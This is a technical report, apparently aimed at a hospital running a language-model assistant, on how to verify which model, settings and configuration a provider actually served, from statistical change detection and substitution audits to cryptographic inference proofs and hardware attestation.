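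This check takes little compute because a model can process a given text much faster than it can generate one. Gond and colleagues put the difference in efficiency at 10 to 100 times. But the check examines only the model's probabilities, so it could have missed the fault at Anthropic, which was in the code that used them. A separate test of the sampling code should confirm that the most likely token always remains among the candidates.

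### Testing the exact build

The tests should use the same compiled files, engine version, settings and type of processor that will serve patients. The fault at Anthropic depended on the batch size, changed with the debugging tools and did not appear on ordinary processors, so a test of one message at a time on an engineer's laptop would probably have missed it.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a simple test for SGLang that sends the same prompts in batches of different sizes and mixtures and counts the distinct outputs. In 50 trials at the normal settings, one type of prompt produced 18 distinct outputs. With deterministic mode on, every prompt produced only one.

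The main cost is hardware. Few hospitals would buy a second server just for tests when one can cost $400,000, as in Brussels. They could instead test at night on the server they already have. They would also have to repeat the tests after every update to the engine, the compiler or the graphics driver.

### Deterministic engines and verified ones

Deterministic kernels keep the order of addition the same regardless of batch size. This makes differential testing much easier, because server load can no longer cause differences in output. It also lets a hospital that runs its own language model reproduce a disputed reply exactly, if it has kept the full prompt and settings.

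Deterministic inference is slower. Thinking Machines Lab needed 42 seconds for a set of 1,000 requests that normally took 26. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of about 34% and recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results. The slowdown can also affect users who don't need determinism. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once and found that total output fell from 931 tokens a second to 415 when one of the requests required a deterministic answer.

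One proposed method generates replies at full speed, then recomputes short stretches in a fixed order and rewrites any that differ. According to *CoRun* (2026), this works well when few requests need determinism, but is slower than using deterministic kernels throughout when all of them do.

A deterministic mode may also not be fully deterministic. *Vosti* (Qin, Du et al., 2026) tested two popular engines by varying the batch size, how the engine split long prompts, and the reuse of earlier work. It also compared the scores from generating a reply with those from reprocessing it. The table shows how many of 784 comparisons matched exactly. Where it gives two figures, they are for different versions of the attention kernel.

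| Engine and mode | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 784 and 784 | 209 and 447 |
| SGLang, default | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 784 and 402 | 291 and 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

A mismatch here means that some bits differed, which is not necessarily a bug and often wouldn't change the reply. But a hospital that tested vLLM's batch-invariant mode with the Llama model and then switched to Gemma would have lost the guarantee without warning.

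Qin and colleagues built Vosti, the engine in the last row, and wrote a machine-checked proof that it is deterministic. The engine has about 14,000 lines of code and the proof about 65,000. In their tests, Vosti generated replies faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but completed whole sessions more slowly than both engines' default modes.

The proof covers one fixed combination of model, settings, hardware and compiler version, and it does not show that the answers are right. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that returned zeros for every request would satisfy the definition of determinism. The hospital would therefore still need to compare Vosti's outputs with those of the original model.

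The proof also assumes that Triton, the compiler that turns Vosti's kernels into machine instructions, works correctly. For ordinary software, the C compiler CompCert has a machine-checked proof that the compiled program does what the source code specifies. Triton has no such proof, so a fault like the one in approximate top-k could still affect a verified engine.

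## Testing which model a hosted API serves

The hospital has no files to compare for the hosted language model. The harness sends a request that names a model, and the provider returns text and a model name. The provider fills in that name, so the name is weak evidence of which model ran. The hospital can learn more by reading what the provider publishes and by running statistical tests on the responses.

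### Aliases and snapshots

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, while an alias is a name that the provider can point at different snapshots. A customer who requests an alias gets each new version without changing any code, so the hospital's test results may describe a model that no longer answers its patients.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that DeepSeek had used one model name, deepseek-chat, for ten documented releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek (2026) later announced that the name would stop working on 24 July 2026 and told customers to request deepseek-v4-flash or deepseek-v4-pro instead. At the end of July it put a retrained model behind deepseek-v4-flash, so even a name with a version number can be an alias. The models in DeepSeek's app and website stayed the same, so a nurse who tried a question in the app that week would not have been testing the new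 API model.

Customers cannot always tell from a model ID whether it is an alias. On Anthropic's API, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, every model ID since the 4.6 generation refers to one fixed set of weights. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling code around those weights can still change under the same ID. Anthropic considers such a change the most likely explanation when a previously stable model starts to behave differently.

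An update is silent if the provider doesn't disclose it. DeepSeek's updates to deepseek-chat were not silent, because its release notes listed them. Tightening a filter without announcing it is a silent update, even if the model's weights stay the same.

### Requests that go to an older model

Routing software chooses which model answers each request. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, is one example. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, automated classifiers check every request. If they flag a cybersecurity request as risky, the less capable Opus 4.8 may answer it instead. Flagged requests about biology or developing frontier language models go to Opus 5. This switching is on by default in Anthropic's apps, which display a notice naming the model that answered. API customers have to turn it on.

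A question about ibuprofen should not trigger a switch, since Anthropic says Opus 5.5 still handles everyday health questions. But the classifiers also read files and search results, so a retrieved passage on toxicology could conceivably trigger a switch even if the patient's message was harmless.

If the hospital keeps model switching turned off, the API refuses the flagged request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* gives an example of a refusal that arrives as a technically successful response with no text. A harness that checked only for errors could send the patient a blank reply.

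If the hospital enables model switching, each response includes the name of the model that wrote it. After a switch, the API may send the rest of the conversation straight to the older model for about an hour. The hospital should record the model name with every reply, or its test results could mix two models without anyone noticing. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, records the name automatically, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*.

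### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall wanted to know whether an outsider could connect a published safety evaluation to the model that an API serves. Their Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, has 29 questions about providers' public documents and APIs. They applied it to nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also put four questions about hosting to seven companies, such as Amazon, that serve other developers' models.

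| What the provider does | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models versioned or dated names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents how to request a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot that it evaluated | 1 |
| Lets an outsider link an API response to an evaluation of the model that wrote it | 0 |

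One person did all the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score but did not score the providers independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would have agreed. The scores also measure only disclosure, so a zero in the last row does not mean that any provider served the wrong model.

OpenAI's GPT-5 safety report gives results for gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, while the API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report does not identify which snapshot produced the results.

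Anthropic is the one provider that names the snapshot it evaluated, but Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit. Some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest result from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. The tested setup can also differ from the one customers use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production, so the results are probably worse than the production system's would be.

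The host can also affect how a model behaves. Microsoft's Azure service by default puts a content filter on OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not have. Together AI publishes the precision at which it runs OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, another host, does not. A hospital that changes hosts should therefore treat its old test results with caution, even if the model's name is the same.

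### Replicate's hashes

The host Replicate already does much of what is needed to tie an evaluation to a running service that changes often. It identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available through its API. An evaluator can publish the hash with the test results, and a customer can later request the version with that hash.

A customer receives only responses from Replicate and cannot compute the hash from them, so it has to trust Replicate to run the version it names. Abraham and Bucknall therefore slightly overstate the case when they conclude that an evaluator can verify that the served model is bit-identical to the tested one. Replicate's example still shows that a company can tie a name permanently to one version while running a commercial service. A provider with secret weights could do the same without revealing them. To be useful to the hospital,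 the hash would also have to cover the system prompt, filters and routing rules.

### Terms that restrict benchmarking

If providers do not supply the link, outsiders can try to test the service, but the terms of use may restrict this. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as restricting benchmarking. Only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) restrict the use of their services to build competing products, and a provider could interpret that restriction as covering some tests.

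Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind in July 2025. According to press reports, Anthropic's concerns included benchmarking. Such a clause probably poses little risk to a hospital that tests its own assistant, since the hospital is not building a rival model. The risk is greater for a research group that publishes comparisons of many providers. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing by auditors and academics. They also propose that providers log every change to a prompt, filter or router, and repeat their safety evaluations after a large change in the system's capabilities.

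### The statistical question

A language model can answer the same message in different ways, so different responses do not prove that the model has changed. The hospital has to test whether two sets of responses come from the same probability distribution. The null hypothesis is that P, the distribution of responses when the hospital ran its safety tests, equals Q, the distribution today. A statistical test measures the difference between the two sets and calculates the p-value, which is how often a difference at least that large would arise if the null hypothesis were true. Researchers usually reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is below 0.05.

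In 2025, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin presented a test called model equality testing. It compares an API's responses with a second set of responses, which can come from the same API at an earlier date or, for an open-weight model, from a copy that the tester runs. The test needs only the text of the responses, so it works with any API.

The test scores two responses as similar if they have the same text at the same positions. It then combines three averages:

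gap = (similarity within the old set) + (similarity within the new set) − 2 × (similarity between the sets)

Suppose two old responses agree at 60% of positions on average, and so do two new ones. If an old and a new response also agree at 60% of positions on average, the gap is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.6 = 0. If they agree at only 50%, the gap is 0.2, and the tester must test whether chance could explain it.

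Model equality testing is expensive because each comparison requires many responses to many prompts. Other early methods were expensive too. The DailyBench project ran a set of benchmark questions on five models four times a day, and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Tracking log probabilities

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a much cheaper, four-step method for APIs that return the logarithms of the highest next-token probabilities, usually the top 5 to 20.

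1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, along with the log probabilities. Repeat this several times.
2. Do the same again at a later date.
3. Average each token's log probability separately for the two dates. If a token is missing from one response, use the lowest value in that response, because the true value cannot be higher.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences over all the tokens.

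For n tokens, where aᵢ is the first average for token i and bᵢ is the second, the result is

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

A one-letter prompt is enough because most changes to a model, such as further training or quantization, alter nearly all of its weights. A change meant to improve answers about law will usually also slightly shift the next-token probabilities after "x".

Rounding differences make log probabilities fluctuate even when the model has not changed, so S is almost never exactly zero. Chauvin and colleagues use a permutation test to decide whether S is too large to be noise. They pool the responses from both dates, then repeatedly split them at random into two new groups of the same size and recompute S. The p-value is the share of random splits for which S is at least as large as it was for the real dates. If the model has not changed, the dates are arbitrary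 labels, so the value of S for the real dates should be typical of the random splits.

### Why three samples are too few

Suppose the hospital sends "x" three times in March and three times in April, and looks at the log probability of only one token. The values are −0.10, −0.11 and −0.12 in March, and −0.50, −0.51 and −0.52 in April. The averages are −0.11 and −0.51, so S = 0.40. The values from the two months do not overlap, so the model appears to have changed.

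There are only 20 ways to split six responses into a first and a second group of three. The real split gives 0.40. So does its mirror image, with the April responses in the first group and the March responses in the second, because S ignores the sign of the difference. The other 18 splits mix the months and give values between 0.12 and 0.15. The p-value is therefore

p = 2/20 = 0.10

This is the lowest p-value that three samples per side can give, however much the model has changed, so the test can never reach 0.05. With four samples per side there are 70 splits, so the lowest possible value is 2/70, or about 0.03. With ten per side, as in Chauvin and colleagues' experiments, there are 184,756 splits, and the lowest value is about 0.00001.

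### Accuracy and cost

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on five small open-weight models. They made 58 altered versions of each, many changed only slightly, such as by a single step of extra training on one conversation. They compared their method with model equality testing and with 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The accuracy column below gives the chance that a method scores a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

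| Method | Accuracy | Yearly cost of hourly samples from one API |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 91.5% | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 87.8% | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 67.0% | $146 |

Log-probability tracking may not be more accurate than the algebra questions, because their margins of error overlap, but it is clearly cheaper. Model equality testing does poorly here partly because many of the changes were tiny. It should do better when a provider swaps in a completely different model.

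A hospital that monitors one model could easily afford the $146 a year that model equality testing costs. The saving from log-probability tracking matters more to a researcher or regulator who wants to monitor the whole market. Hourly samples from 189 APIs would cost about $27,600 a year with model equality testing and about $26 with log-probability tracking.

### Four months of monitoring

Chauvin and colleagues sampled 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months, where each endpoint is one model at one provider's address. They collected over 1.7 million responses from 10 providers and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Adjusted for how long they observed each endpoint, this is about one change per endpoint every 14 months.

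To find these changes, they compared each day's samples with the next day's and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They did not use the permutation test because, run every hour with a 5% false-alarm rate, it would raise about 438 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed. Their strict rule probably missed some small changes that the permutation test would have caught.

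Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about some of the earlier ones. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Of the 37, 34 affected open-weight models, and the researchers found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. A hospital that rents an open-weight model from a host should therefore not assume that it gets the published version unaltered.

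The main drawback is that most APIs do not return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, which gives access to models from many providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded returned them. Providers can also restrict the method unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through OpenRouter, which makes each sample more expensive.

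A newer method doesn't use log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts after which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. At the lowest temperature setting, the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so that it returns the same token every time. To find these prompts, the tester sends random ones three times each and keeps those that gave more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial APIs. The researchers tried the method on 131 endpoints and reported that it cost about a thirtieth as much as other methods that use only text.

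### Shadow APIs

These methods compare a service with its own past, so they would miss a provider that had served the wrong model from the start. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (March 2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues looked for this kind of substitution in what they call shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models without disclosing where they get it. Many customers live in countries where the models' developers do not sell access. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, then picked three popular ones and tested eight models on each.

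Researchers tested 24 endpoints with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a fixed set of questions and identifies the known model with the most similar answers. For 11 of the endpoints, the closest match was not the model the service claimed to sell. On test endpoints where the researchers knew the true model, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of those serving the claimed model and missed 5% of substitutions. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 endpoints that all served the claimed model would produce fewer than one mismatch on average, so chance is very unlikely to explain 11.

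LLMmap is less reliable at identifying which model the service used instead. At two services, it matched "GPT-5" to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics, while Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size to GLM-4-9B, scored 3% on the same test. LLMmap may have picked the nearest match because the true substitute was not in its database.

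An API can pass a fingerprint test and still give worse answers than the official one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, through the official API, but only about 37% through each of the three shadow APIs. LLMmap's fingerprint test identified the model correctly at all three. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money, but they could not confirm this.

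They also applied model equality testing, which found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons. On the endpoints with known models, it missed about 19% of substitutions and wrongly flagged about 5% of honest cases. It found no difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics at any of the three services, although all three performed badly on medical questions. A hospital that tests a model should therefore include real patient questions, because the model may pass on one kind of prompt and fail on another.

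The hospital would presumably buy its language model from an official source, but its filter vendor might use a cheap reseller, and the hospital might not know. A high price is no protection, since Zhang and colleagues found no relation between a service's prices and how far its accuracy fell short.

### Partial substitution

A provider can save money less noticeably by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. If it does this with one request in ten, the average response barely changes.

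Detection is harder because honest providers run the same model with different settings. Some use a higher temperature, discourage repeated words or add their own system prompt. These choices change the text, so a test that allows only one standard configuration may wrongly flag an honest provider. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) therefore use the broader null hypothesis that the responses come from the claimed model under any one of a range of legitimate settings.

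A test published in October 2026 is based on the assumption that a change of settings shifts all the responses together, whereas partial substitution adds a few that stand out from the rest.

1. Run each response through a trusted copy of the claimed model and measure how surprising the model finds it. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it.
2. Subtract the total surprise that the model would expect from its own text, and divide by the standard deviation. If the model expects a total of 40 with a standard deviation of 5, a response with a total of 58 scores (58 − 40)/5 = 3.6.
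3. Recompute the scores at different temperatures and choose the one that brings their sum closest to zero. This removes most of the shift that honest settings cause.
4. Count the responses that still score above 3, and flag the provider if there are too many.

To set a limit on the count, Mei and colleagues ran the claimed model themselves under 16 to 19 legitimate settings. They chose the limit so that no setting would trigger a false alarm more than 5% of the time. For 200 responses, it was between 5 and 8.

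The researchers measured false-alarm rates on 26 real endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B and showed no sign of unusual settings. The highest rate was 6.9%. The researchers could not confirm that these providers were honest, but if any substituted models, the test did not detect it.

The detection tests used a mix of real responses from cheaper models and responses from the genuine model. The table gives the chance of detecting substitution for Qwen3.8-27B with 200 requests and responses of ordinary length.

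| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The test easily detects a model from another developer, but it almost never detects the previous release when that release's own developer serves it. Doubling the number of requests to 400 did not help. This gap matters because an older release is an obvious substitute for a provider to use.

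Under the same broad null hypothesis, model equality testing detected none of the 10% substitutions in the main comparisons. Mei and colleagues adapted the test themselves and gave it only two responses per prompt, so its inventors might have got better results. Broadening the null hypothesis makes any test less sensitive, because a dishonest provider can hide more within the variation it allows.

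The test also depends on a correct list of legitimate settings. When the researchers left out settings that discourage repetition, the test wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short responses. With the full list, it still flagged a provider that openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with longer ones. That provider had not substituted a model, but a hospital would probably want to know about the extra prompt.

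An audit costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes a few minutes on a graphics processor. But it requires the claimed model's weights, so the hospital can audit only open-weight models this way, not closed ones such as Claude or GPT.

### What a detected change leaves open

A statistical test can give strong evidence that responses have changed, but it does not identify the cause. New weights, an edited system prompt and a different type of graphics processor can all cause a positive result. On one endpoint in the study by Chauvin and colleagues, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. The likely cause was a superficial change to the tokenizer, and the model may not have changed.

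The size of a change is also a poor guide to its importance for safety. The most sensitive tests can detect one extra training step, which may make no practical difference to patients. But a new routing rule that sends only questions about medicines to a weaker model would not change the response to "x". The hospital has to retest the rule about doses to find out whether the assistant still obeys it.

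All these tests also assume that the provider treats test requests like any others. A dishonest provider that can recognise test requests could answer them with the right model and send patients' messages to a different one.

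## Obtaining proof of what a provider ran

Statistical tests can show that a sample of responses probably came from the expected model, but not what produced the one reply that a patient is complaining about. Without publishing its weights, a provider could give stronger evidence through a cryptographic proof, records that an auditor can recompute, or a signed statement from the hardware that ran the model.

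### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it, here the model's weights. It has three stages.

1. Commitment. The provider publishes a short fingerprint of the weights. The fingerprint does not reveal them, and the provider cannot later find different weights that fit it.
2. Proof. After answering a request, the provider computes a file showing that weights with this fingerprint turn this prompt into this reply.
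3. Check. The hospital runs a program on the fingerprint, prompt, reply and proof, and the program accepts or rejects them.

The check has to take far less work than running the model, and randomness makes this possible. Language models mostly multiply matrices. Suppose the provider claims that A × B = C, where A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks a random vector, say r = (1, 10), and compares two results:

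A × (B × r) = A × (65, 87) = (239, 543)

C × r = (239, 543)

If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, the second result would be (239, 553). For matrices with n rows and columns, this check takes about 3n² multiplications instead of n³. If the checker draws each number in r from two billion possibilities, the chance that a wrong C passes is at most one in two billion.

The provider must fix C before it learns r. Both sides can avoid a live exchange by deriving r from a hash of everything the provider has already committed to. Real systems extend the idea to whole models and to checkers who cannot see the matrices. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer of a model separately and includes a fingerprint of the layer's input and output, so the checker can confirm that each layer started from the previous layer's result. The proof hides the weights from the checker, but the provider still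 reads the patient's message.

### How fast proofs have become

Older proofs were slow, though not as slow as some papers claim. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) estimated that zkLLM, a 2024 system, would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model, by multiplying 986 seconds by 2,000. But the 986 seconds is the time a provider takes to commit to the weights, which it does once per model, and one proof can cover a whole reply. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares zkLLM's reported proving time of 803 seconds with its own run on 2,048 tokens. If the 803 seconds also covers 2,048 tokens, a proof takes about 13 minutes, or 0.4 seconds a token.

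Anthropic released FlashProve, a much faster research prototype, on 2 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it proves about 110 tokens a second for Llama 4 Maverick on one H100 graphics processor. Llama 4 Maverick is an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. The commitment takes 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

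Proving still takes 70 to 95 times as much processor time as reading the same text with the inference engine vLLM. The ratio would be smaller if proving were compared with writing a reply, which takes more processor time than reading a prompt.

By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token of a reply, but an optional setting checks every token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that FlashProve does not check random sampling, and that a reply somebody has cut short still passes as a shorter reply. In the hospital's case, the cut could remove a last sentence telling the patient to phone a doctor.

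Solberg's own system, Sable, covers every generated token, the stopping rule, and sampling from an agreed random seed. It proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for about 6.4 cents. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable suits only open-weight models.

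*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method, in which the provider reveals the values along one path of neurons through the network. Committing to the values and opening the path takes the provider milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof on a model with 7 billion parameters. However, the provider also has to reveal the weights on that path.

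### The model that the proof covers

FlashProve and Sable avoid rounding differences by proving a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. This version often picks different words. Solberg reports that FlashProve's top token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. If each position had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, a 50-token reply would match throughout only about 3% of the time:

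0.932⁵⁰ ≈ 0.03

Unsurprisingly, then, none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's integer model at every token, as Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. A provider that wanted exact proofs would have to serve the integer model to patients, and the hospital would have to repeat its safety tests on that model. The loss of quality may be modest, since Sable's integer versions of two models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

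*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to prove runs of the floating-point model that customers actually use. The provider commits to its weights, hidden system prompt and sampling rule. It records values while the model runs, then proves a random sample of the steps, allowing for a small rounding error in each.

At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. If it skips half, each sampled step has a 50% chance of exposing it, so 105 samples all miss with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A provider could keep redrawing the sample until it missed every skipped step, but 2⁶⁴ attempts would still give it only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of success. Lowering the limit on skipped computation from half to a tenth makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work. Song also leaves out some unusual cheats, including one that could save about 70% of the work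 of reading a prompt, with an unknown effect on quality. In one of the less strict modes, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, so the method is far from ready for a large commercial model.

A customer who relies on any of these proofs has to trust the cryptography and the software. FlashProve proves its protocol correct in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and provides a slow verifier written in Lean. The fast verifier has no such guarantee, although it agreed with the slow one on every test proof. The paper does not claim that its description, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, and it warns that proving time might leak information about the weights.

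### Recomputation by an auditor

An auditor who has the weights can run the prompt and the finished reply through the model again, which is faster than generating the reply. The provider only has to keep a compact record of some intermediate values for the auditor to compare with the rerun.

TOPLOC, the method that Ong and colleagues developed, makes one record for every 32 tokens.

1. The provider takes the 128 largest numbers from the model's last layer, since rounding disturbs large numbers less than small ones.
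2. It finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 positions and values, and stores only the polynomial's coefficients. This takes 258 bytes instead of 262,000 for the full set of values.
3. The auditor recomputes the layer and compares its largest numbers with those in the record.

The auditor cannot require an exact match, because an honest provider's graphics processors may round differently from the auditor's. TOPLOC therefore allows up to 38 of the 128 numbers to differ in exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its rough size. It also limits how much the remaining digits may differ. In tests with different processors and software, honest runs had at most 28 mismatches. When Ong and colleagues secretly added an instruction to praise tacos, the runs had at least 67.

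Smaller changes, such as a slightly reworded prompt or a little extra training, would probably be much harder to detect. Eight-bit precision also looked so similar to 16-bit that an auditor might need the same hardware as the provider to tell them apart.

A provider can also cheat without using the tolerance. It can write the reply with a cheap model, run the finished text once through the expensive model, and submit the resulting values. The record will match perfectly because it contains only what the expensive model computes when it processes the text.

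Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, close much of this gap by checking how the model chose each token. The provider and auditor share the random seed. Many inference engines choose a token by adding seeded random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total, so the auditor can repeat the choice and measure the gap:

gap = auditor's highest total − auditor's total for the provider's token

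Suppose the auditor's totals are 5.3 for "not" and 5.0 for "never". The gap is 0 if the provider wrote "not" and 0.3 if it wrote "never". The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with a limit based on honest runs. Honest providers and auditors agreed on more than 98% of tokens.

With 300 tokens, this method reliably detected a model quantized to four bits, but subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A slightly altered model produces the same token as the original more than 95% of the time, so each token provides little evidence. A second version of DiFR compares compressed intermediate values and needs only two tokens to detect four-bit quantization, but it does not check how the provider sampled the tokens.

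The more kinds of honest hardware the auditor allows for, the more a dishonest provider can change without being detected. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled several honest setups for one model, the average gap no longer reliably detected a small rise in temperature, or a fault that 1% of the time picked at random between the two most likely tokens. Other ways of combining the gaps worked better, but an average over thousands of tokens can still hide a deliberate change to one word in one patient's reply. If the provider and auditor used the same deterministic engine on the same hardware, the auditor could require an exact match.

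### Hardware that signs a measurement

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that encrypts its memory and keeps out the machine's other software, including the operator's. It can also produce an attestation of what it is running. The chip hashes the software as it loads and signs this hash, called a measurement, with a secret key that the chipmaker vouches for. The customer checks the signature, compares the measurement with a published one, and only then sends any data. The measurement covers the model's weights only if it includes their hash or the measured software checks them.

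Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI features for Apple devices, is the best-known case. When Apple announced it in 2024, the company promised to publish the software image of every production build (quoted in Willison, 2024). Apple's devices send data only to servers that can attest that they run published software. Outside researchers can inspect each release, check the public log of releases and start a release on a Mac, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024).

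Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company extended the system in 2026 to NVIDIA graphics processors in Google's data centres. Apple keeps a ledger of every machine there. For components that could leak users' data if compromised, it requires attestations that rest on at least two independent vendors, so someone who stole one vendor's key could not forge the whole attestation.

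In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on Intel's and AMD's latest protections. The attacker puts a small device between a memory module and its slot to record the traffic. The same data in the same place is always encrypted to the same text, so the attacker can recognise repeated values and work out secret keys. The attacker can then use a stolen attestation key to sign a false measurement. CyberInsider reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that the attacker must also take over the machine's operating system. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that the attack also breaks attestation for NVIDIA's graphics processors, which depends on Intel's or AMD's protected virtual machines.

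Intel and AMD replied that they don't promise their products will stop attacks that require physical access. That is reasonable for customers worried about remote hackers, but the hospital wants to check the provider's own claim. The provider, or the data centre it rents from, can open the machine and controls its operating system. Attestation is therefore good evidence that accidents or outside intruders haven't changed what ran, but weaker evidence that a determined provider hasn't.

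Hardware attestation should take far less computation than a cryptographic proof, because the processor runs the model normally and signs only a short statement. However, it works only on chips that support it. Song notes that it does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, and Anthropic runs Claude partly on TPUs.

### Evidence for the hospital's hosted model

The methods differ in how much they cover beyond the weights.

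| Method | Weights | Hidden system prompt | Provider's filters | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Yes, in the integer version | Only if the checker has the prompt | No | A reply from another model fails |
| FlashProve-Next | Yes, up to the chosen threshold | Yes | Only with a separate commitment | A reply from another model fails |
| Recomputation | Yes, within the tolerance | Only if the auditor has the prompt | No | A reply from another model usually fails |
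| Trusted hardware | If the measured software checks them | If the measurement includes it | If they run in the measured software | If it runs in the measured software |

FlashProve would need about 78 minutes on one H100 to prove a day's 500 messages of 1,024 tokens each. Checking the proofs would take the hospital about 2.4 hours, and storing them would take 9.4 GB. This is manageable, but 1,024 tokens is only about 750 words, and the harness's instructions and a few leaflet passages could easily exceed that. Proofs would also arrive too late to block a bad reply, because FlashProve works in batches of 24 requests and each batch takes nearly four minutes.

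Recomputation needs very little storage. TOPLOC's records for 500 replies averaging 300 tokens take up about 1.2 MB. The hospital cannot do the audit itself. An outside auditor would need the weights, the system prompt and real patient messages, so the provider and the hospital would both have to trust the auditor with confidential material. But the auditor could choose replies at random after the provider had filed its records, so the provider would not know in advance which requests to treat honestly.

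Few of these options are available to buy. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy FlashProve. The start-up Attestable announced its own proofs in August 2026 and reports 53 to 77 tokens a second. It has not published its code, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company labels its results as alpha. None of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall scored that month let an outsider link a response to an evaluation.

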